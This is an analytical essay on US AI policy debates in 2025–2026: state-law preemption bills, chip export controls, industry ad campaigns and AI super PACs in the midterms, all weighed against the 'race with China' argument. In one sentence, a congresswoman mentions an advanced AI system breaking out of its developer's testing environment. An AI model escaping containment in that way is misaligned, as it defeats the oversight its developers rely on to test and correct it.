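The burden of state laws on small firms is a better argument for preemption than competition with China. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a Multistate.ai count cited by S&P Global. A company that sells software online usually has customers in every state even when it is new, so it can't avoid these laws by basing itself in a state with few of them. The cost of working out what a law requires hardly depends on the company's size. If complying with each new law cost $50,000, ten laws would cost $500,000, which is negligible for Google but might pay for several of a start-up's engineers. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued from the history of other digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

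Another objection to state AI laws is that if companies find it easier to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislators end up governing people who can't vote for them. House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy complained in a letter that the RAISE Act could make New York a "de facto national regulator".

Both points are reasonable, but the one about small firms applies to different laws from the ones that matter to the race. The frontier laws place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and no ordinary start-up trains a model above their computing threshold. The laws that do cover small firms address other subjects, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. That could be a nuisance for a company with ten employees, but it seems unlikely to help China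 overtake OpenAI.

Three similar laws also burden the large developers much less than fifty different ones would. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and hires an auditor every year meets the strictest version of the main duties. This could change if other states pass conflicting laws, so the companies have some reason to want a federal rule first.

### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

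Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI, and general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy would have continued to apply.

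In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties modelled on the state frontier laws, and in one respect stricter than any of them. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, large frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed private auditor, with access to unredacted documents, to check compliance and judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office in charge of the system, would have had an authorised budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general would have shared the job of enforcement.

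OpenAI had offered far less in March 2025, when it proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government in exchange for protection from state laws. The June draft would have given companies temporary relief in exchange for compulsory audits.

The draft's wording left it unclear how much power the states would lose. Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt others, such as AB 2013. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill did not make this distinction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws. The line between development and use is also hard to draw. For example, a state might pass a law about chatbots for children that companies could obey only by training their models differently.

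The China argument had become much vaguer by this stage. In April, Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* had predicted that Republicans would say a patchwork of state rules would "give China an advantage". When they announced the draft, Obernolte spoke only of making sure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan spoke only of meeting the dangers "without smothering American innovation". Both sponsors wanted new federal duties, so they could hardly argue that rules on frontier developers would make the United States lose the race.

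Their opponents were mostly concerned with what states could do in future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the bill would turn the current floor under state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Industry and labour groups objected too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said it "should not be passed" as it stood, and asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

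In July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders restricting a frontier developer's activities if a catastrophe was imminent, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, whose legal director had criticised Trump's order, now supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it an improvement but still objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

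The narrower version would do little for small firms, on whose behalf Trump had attacked the patchwork. It would replace rules that mostly apply to large developers and leave in place most of the state laws that a start-up selling a chatbot or a hiring tool must follow. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, praised it for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", which is different from relief from state laws.

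One of the sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, used the race argument to support guardrails. She noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and said that both innovation and guardrails were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

### Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs. Other federal proposals included one by Blackburn and a frontier AI framework by Senator Maria Cantwell. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase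 State AI* (2026).

Supporters narrowed the proposals each time they needed votes. The House began with a ten-year override of nearly all state AI laws. In his order, Trump told his advisers to exempt child safety laws from any preemption bill. The June draft would have overridden only state laws on model development, for three years. By July, the preemption covered only catastrophic risk, where federal duties would replace state ones. Supporters had to give up this much because the fear of losing to China was not enough to win over Congress. The China argument had more influence inside the White House, where Trump could issue an order without a vote.

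The companies still benefited from delay. SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws in force in 2026, and for most of the year OpenAI and its competitors released models without any binding federal safety rules. But Congress hadn't passed any such rules before the campaign began either, so the campaign doesn't fully explain their absence.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible. Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce their bill, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

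## Chip exports, where the same argument supports opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must win the AI race, but Anthropic wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to be allowed to sell them there. Both companies assume that American decisions can change what China builds, which departs from the first step of the China argument.

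### Withhold the chips or sell them

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that only strictly enforced export controls could keep China from getting "millions of chips", The Next Web reported. He thought such controls could determine whether the world had one leading AI power or two. In December 2026 he still opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

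This policy benefits Anthropic commercially. It leaves Chinese competitors with less computing power, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China remain available to American buyers, including Anthropic. But the policy also follows from Amodei's long-standing fear of what China would do with powerful AI, so the commercial benefit doesn't show that he is insincere.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also bases his argument on the race. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". According to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, he believes access to American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent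 on them, while a complete ban would push China to expand its own chip industry. He accepts some limits for national security.

Nvidia's interest is obvious. In 2025 Huang complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the definition of winning most useful to Nvidia. He said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", Transformer reported. The stack is everything from chips to finished AI models. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. Selling a chip to a Chinese company can therefore count as a small victory by his definition, while by Amodei's it helps China. Sacks also invested in technology companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, but his financial interest in chip exports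 was less direct than Huang's.

OpenAI took a position between theirs, proposing to shut China out while making sales to most other countries easier. That would hold back its Chinese competitors and enlarge its own market.

### Delay and inevitability

If China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does, export controls would cost American companies sales without changing the outcome. OpenAI therefore needs to explain why, in the same submission, it asked for limits on China and cited Chinese competition as an argument against state AI laws.

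Huang also thinks US policy can slow Chinese progress. He predicts that Chinese chipmakers will improve faster if Washington bans chip sales to China and more slowly if they have to compete with Nvidia. He and Amodei mainly disagree about which Chinese companies matter. Amodei worries about those that train models, and Huang about those that make chips. Both could be right, because a ban could leave Chinese labs short of computing power for years while giving Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, the customers it needs to catch up.

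The better policy then depends partly on when AGI arrives. As Transformer pointed out, the case for cutting off China's chips is strongest if AGI is close, because a few years of shortage could decide who gets it first. If AGI is far off, it may matter more whose technology most of the world uses. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", which fits the administration's interest in exports.

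The best way to reconcile controls with the inevitability claim is to say that China will build advanced AI eventually, but controls can delay it. This position is coherent, and it explains why someone might want both strict controls and a fast-moving American industry. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who favours tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, told senators in June 2026 that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained".

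But this position weakens the case against domestic rules. Suppose controls set Chinese labs back by twelve months and a safety law delays American labs by one. America would still be eleven months further ahead than it would have been with neither policy. An opponent of the law could answer that the lead is too small to give up even a month of it, and might be right. That answer depends on estimates of both delays, which the companies that cited China in opposing state laws rarely gave.

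The narrower claim, that America's rules for its own developers don't change what China builds, is also still defensible. Chips are a physical input that Chinese labs need, while a reporting requirement in California takes nothing from them. But lobbyists who take this view have to explain why one American decision affects Chinese developers and another doesn't, rather than simply say that nothing will stop China.

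Export controls are rules on American companies, and Nvidia's case against them closely follows the China argument. Nvidia argues that China will get AI chips anyway, that the controls hurt American sellers more than Chinese ones, and that the lost sales harm America more than the controls protect it. An AI developer that rejects this reasoning from Nvidia should apply the same standard to its own arguments against rules on its models. Anthropic is more consistent than most, since it has at least accepted that compulsory testing might be necessary.

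### From the October 2022 controls to the H200

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The push seems to have come mainly from security officials and researchers rather than from companies lobbying for an advantage. The two groups had some ties, though. Transformer reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, had funded two think tanks that helped shape the administration's approach. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

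Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H800, that it could legally sell in China. After Washington tightened the controls in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Washington added further restrictions in 2024.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the system to third countries, with caps meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through those countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it, and didn't replace the caps with another general limit.

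In spring 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales to China and left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In the summer it allowed sales again. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Huang lobbied Trump personally, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. In March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called Trump's reversal "a strategic misstep".

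Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told CNBC that the policy's aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were furious and told developers not to buy the H20. Phenomenal World reported that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later.

Beijing's reaction is a problem for the dependence theory. If the Chinese government is determined not to rely on American chips, it can limit purchases whenever reliance becomes uncomfortable, and it can support Huawei whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell. But officials wouldn't have needed to tell companies to stop buying the H20 if the companies had preferred Chinese chips. Nvidia was right that they wanted its products, but that demand gave Washington little influence over Beijing.

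The administration went further in early 2026, when it approved exports of the H200, a more powerful chip but still not Nvidia's best. One condition was that American buyers had an adequate supply. For most of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia got more of what it wanted than Anthropic, which had asked for an end to H20 sales and got one that lasted a few months.

### The defence bill

Congress began to move the other way in July 2026, when lawmakers added three export control measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the measures as such a threat. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the measures.

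Nvidia had won a similar fight in 2025. With White House support, it persuaded lawmakers to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In his December 2026 testimony, Huang said one of his principles was that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the act, asked him why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it if he now agreed with it.

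A scandal changed the fight in November 2026. Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. Huang told senators that he hadn't believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he had never given her confidential information. While he was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it still had permission.

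*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described the three measures as they stood in early December. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Measure | What it would do | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | The president's freedom to approve sales, and rented computing power |
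| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling through third countries |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after allies have had 150 days to align their own rules | Foreign suppliers that American rules don't fully cover |

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He gave it on 3 December, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that he had not publicly supported them before. Opening Huang's hearing the same day, he said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the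 Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military and also "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home. Her two aims are compatible if export controls slow China more than the domestic rules slow America, though someone who accepts the China argument would call them contradictory.

By December 2026, lawmakers could cite a scandal and an admission from Huang that smuggling was taking place. The race argument doesn't explain the timing of Scott's endorsement, because lawmakers could already have used it in 2025, when Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Washington couldn't claim to want to win the race while "aggressively protecting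 loopholes for China to exploit".

The administration was divided. Trump had approved action on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule that Dille called the first policy response to the scandal (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). It targeted diverted chips and Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Stuttaford welcomed the rule as overdue but wondered whether Beijing would retaliate (*Nvidia*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, another senior official, promised tighter controls if chips had reached China (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

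Trump sounded less worried. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* that Trump said newer chips would make Blackwell obsolete fairly soon and suggested he might not mind selling it to China then. This is closer to the AI Overwatch Act than it sounds, because Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year, and an 18-month ban would let China buy each generation after American companies had moved on to a better one. Both approaches aim to delay China, but they differ on how long the delay should last and who decides.

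By 5 December Congress had not passed the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to accept almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

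### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that controls work comes from chip manufacturing. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in the autumn of 2025, Chris McGuire, a former national security official, pointed to Huawei's record. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it made no AI chips until 2024, and that chip was substantially worse than Nvidia's. Huawei could evidently still design good chips, so the loss of access is the most likely explanation. But the restrictions that cut off its access targeted Huawei specifically and came before the general controls of October 2022.

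McGuire also compared output, citing a press report that Huawei was on course to make about 300,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia was making about 5 million, each five or six times as powerful. On those figures, Nvidia was producing roughly 80 to 100 times as much computing power. The companies' published plans for later chips implied that Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. Huawei would then have to make about 200 million chips a year to produce as much total computing power as Nvidia.

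These numbers may be inaccurate. McGuire had worked on the policy he was defending, company plans change, and other analysts thought Huawei could already make millions of chips. Still, Nvidia would be far ahead even if the numbers were off by a factor of ten. They are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark that autumn that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire thought government policy encouraged such exaggeration, because if companies can export only chips slightly better than China's best, they gain by making Chinese chips sound better than they are.

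The effect on Chinese AI models is less clear. Amodei took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls were working, while Phenomenal World described a "catch-22" for supporters of the controls. If DeepSeek had managed without American chips, the controls were irrelevant, and if it had obtained them illegally, the controls had failed. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had evaded the rules by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

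But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek therefore relied on American hardware, much of which it could have bought legally before Washington tightened the rules in 2023. Its success shows that the original limit was too loose to keep a capable lab from training a strong model, but it is much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with Huawei's chips alone.

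Jin and colleagues looked for signs that the controls had changed how Chinese developers work. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects, usually to modify them. Around major American policy events, the average number of weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by only 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the controls spurred China to replace American technology with its own.

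These results fit Huang's warning that restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, but they don't establish that the controls were the cause. ChatGPT came out a month after the October 2022 controls and gave developers everywhere a reason to work on language models. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software and technological independence for years. Nor does greater efficiency mean that Chinese labs have caught up. If they had been able to buy more chips, they might have developed the same methods and trained larger models as well.

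Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. At the December hearing Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, most of them much weaker than Nvidia's.

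If the estimate is right, Chinese developers have never had to rely only on the chips Washington meant them to have, so their progress isn't evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. The smuggling also counts against the claim that China already has good substitutes, because Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips if Huawei could supply enough chips of the same quality.

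## Advertising, campaign money and public opinion

AI companies and investors have also paid to promote the China argument to the public through advertisements, influencers and election spending. The groups they funded cited China more readily when asking people to oppose regulation in general than when defending a data centre in a particular town. The groups did badly in the close races they entered in the November 2026 midterms. That result is weak evidence about the China argument's effect on voters, because it was a very bad year for Republicans and voters had other complaints about AI.

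### American Edge

Meta gave $38 million to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, over fiscal years 2019 and 2020, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, which drew on tax filings and CNBC's coverage. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22, but it can keep its donors anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether that money also came from Meta. The group campaigned against antitrust bills before it turned to AI.

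Between February and June 2024 the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, which reached 6 to 7.5 million people. Transformer found that the ads repeatedly argued that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake America. One ad called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group also supplied a letter for supporters to send to their representatives, warning that China was "already accelerating its lead" in AI patent filings. The ads never specified which bills they opposed, so readers could not judge whether those bills would slow AI developers.

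In May 2025 the group moved to television with an ad called "Values" and planned to spend a seven-figure sum on it. Axios (2025) quoted from the script, which begins "America is in a race with China" and adds that whoever dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence will define the future". Mentioning open-source AI suited Meta, which gives away its Llama models. The ad came out two weeks before the House voted to block state AI laws.

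The quoted lines cover only the first half of the China argument, that there is a race and that the winner gains a great deal. They end with "We must protect our competitive edge", with no explanation of what that requires. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, was more explicit elsewhere, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", Transformer reported.

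Kelly defended the 2024 campaign by saying that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace America as the world's technology leader, and that intelligence officials had warned about the consequences. Those are good reasons to tell the public about China, but they don't explain why the ads attacked legislation they didn't name.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and it wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws.

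The super PAC Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Its next report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) shows that it received another $25.2 million between January and March 2026 and had $51.1 million left. By then Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). These four people had therefore supplied over 99% of the money. Press reports said the group launched with around $100 million, about twice what it raised in 2025, so that figure probably included pledges.

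Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and another to support state candidates who share its views. States were passing most of the country's AI rules, so a company that disliked those rules had good reason to spend money on state politics.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Before the group's first campaign, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would promote federal over state regulation. By August 2026 it held about $50 million in cash. Transformer found in FEC data that Leading the Future gave it $500,000 in 2025, while NOTUS appears to put the amount at $5 million, a tenth of what the group later held.

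Build American AI recruited supporters with ads that asked people to help American AI companies "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home" by giving their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By early March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on such ads, roughly a dollar a name, and was advertising a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters.

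The list shows that the slogan could get people to fill in a form, but not that they would oppose a safety law. Some of the ads told viewers that Congress "must act now", or asked them to support Trump's call for a national standard, so some people may have thought they were asking for more regulation. But a long list can be useful even if few people on it care much. Transformer compared this one to Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose sign-ups helped make the wishes of a few executives look like those of a "crypto voter".

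The group also reportedly paid social media influencers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid for videos casting China as a technological threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which also relies on WIRED, links the campaign to Build American AI. The suggested themes were the risks of Chinese AI progress to American jobs, data privacy and national security. Unlike the television ad "Values", a video by a familiar influencer looks like a personal opinion unless the influencer mentions the payment.

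### Data centres and Chinese propaganda

The China argument applies better to data centres than to most AI rules. When a town blocks a data centre, America loses that computing power unless the company builds somewhere else, while China is quickly expanding its electricity supply. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

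Yet Build American AI seems to have played China down when it defended data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) described a multimillion-dollar campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios summarised the message as saying that America should build what it needs to "lead the world in AI" without harming families, local communities or the environment. The group said new data centres must "benefit communities first", and it praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use. Axios's account doesn't mention China. The group may have judged that a lead over China wouldn't reassure people worried about their electricity bills.

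In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists. Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were making "a co-ordinated push" to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". He also wrote that Beijing, unable to build faster than America, "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". His evidence was a *Washington Free Beacon* article about Chinese state media coverage of the rising energy costs that come with American data centres.

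Part of this is plausible, since Beijing would benefit if America built fewer data centres and does run covert campaigns aimed at Americans. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI disrupted four Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to write English-language posts, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Washington Is Helping Beijing “Tell China’s Story Well”*. But those posts stirred up arguments about foreign aid and the Chinese Communist Party, not data centres.

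Experts told Capelouto that the idea that China was meaningfully driving the opposition was far-fetched. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, said Chinese state media tend to pick up disputes Americans are already having and were probably "riding that wave". Kelly's evidence fits Sacks's explanation at least as well as his own, because Chinese outlets could report on energy costs only after Americans had begun complaining about them. To support his claim, Kelly would need to show that the propaganda reached many opponents of data centres and changed their minds.

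The breadth of the opposition also makes his claim hard to believe. In November 2026 voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas whom Build American AI praised, had paused new grid approvals until an audit was complete. People in these places could have learned about power prices or construction from their own bills and neighbours.

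### What senators repeated

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the industry's ideas in what senators said. She studied a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme.

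Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies serve the nation's values and interests. She calls the third "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said China was insisting that its AI reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted America to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

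These examples show that senators and executives talked in similar ways, but not that the senators learned to talk this way from the executives. Coons made his remark at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Her evidence on inevitability has the same problem. Dally told senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first hearing. Coons and Booker might have picked up these ideas from earlier lobbying, or from six years of talk in Washington about a race with China.

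Leach also overstates how much the industry dominated the hearings. She writes that its representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her table lists all 21 witnesses and classes only eight of them simply as "Tech Industry". Several others were prominent critics of AI companies. She gives representative quotations rather than counts, so her study can't show how common the national framing was.

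That framing also didn't always lead to a demand for fewer rules. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a licensing agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, doubted that anyone would pause AI development, but in the passage Leach quotes, he blamed a "gold rush" among developers and didn't mention China.

### What voters told pollsters

Public opinion seems to favour caution. In 2024 Transformer cited a poll that came close to testing the China argument. Both Republican and Democratic voters thought "taking a careful controlled approach" was more important than "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too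 slowly.

The 2024 wording implies a race between countries but doesn't name China, and naming it might have changed some answers. The wording also favours caution, since "careful" sounds sensible and "as fast as possible" sounds reckless. The AP-NORC result is only about pace. The 64% may include many people who think AI is developing too fast but don't want America to slow down by itself. Pollsters could test this better by asking whether a particular rule was worth a stated loss of America's lead over China.

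### The November 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, an Anthropic-backed network that wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by groups that favour light regulation at $27.9 million and spending by their opponents at $44.4 million.

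| Network | Main sources of money | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost its competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost; nine were Republicans |

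The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear success for the campaign against state AI laws.

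After that the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Money spent in safe seats can make a super PAC look more influential than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake reported that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White found that they had won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

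In the general election, the Leading the Future network spent most heavily on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. One of them, Building the Future, spent $2.51 million, by Transformer's count. It began running ads only in mid-October, and Citation Needed describes it as the network's arm for promoting data centres. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

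Party explains most of these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute mostly lost. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's choice, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Public First's winning Democrats included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, but he was running in California, a heavily Democratic state.

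Even people who voted on AI had different concerns. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure combines people angry about a local building project with people afraid of losing their jobs or of AI itself. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside certain local contests, and Smith noted that it was rarely the main issue in the campaign. A South Carolinian who voted against Graham because of data centres, or because she was a Republican, had not necessarily rejected the idea that safety laws help China.

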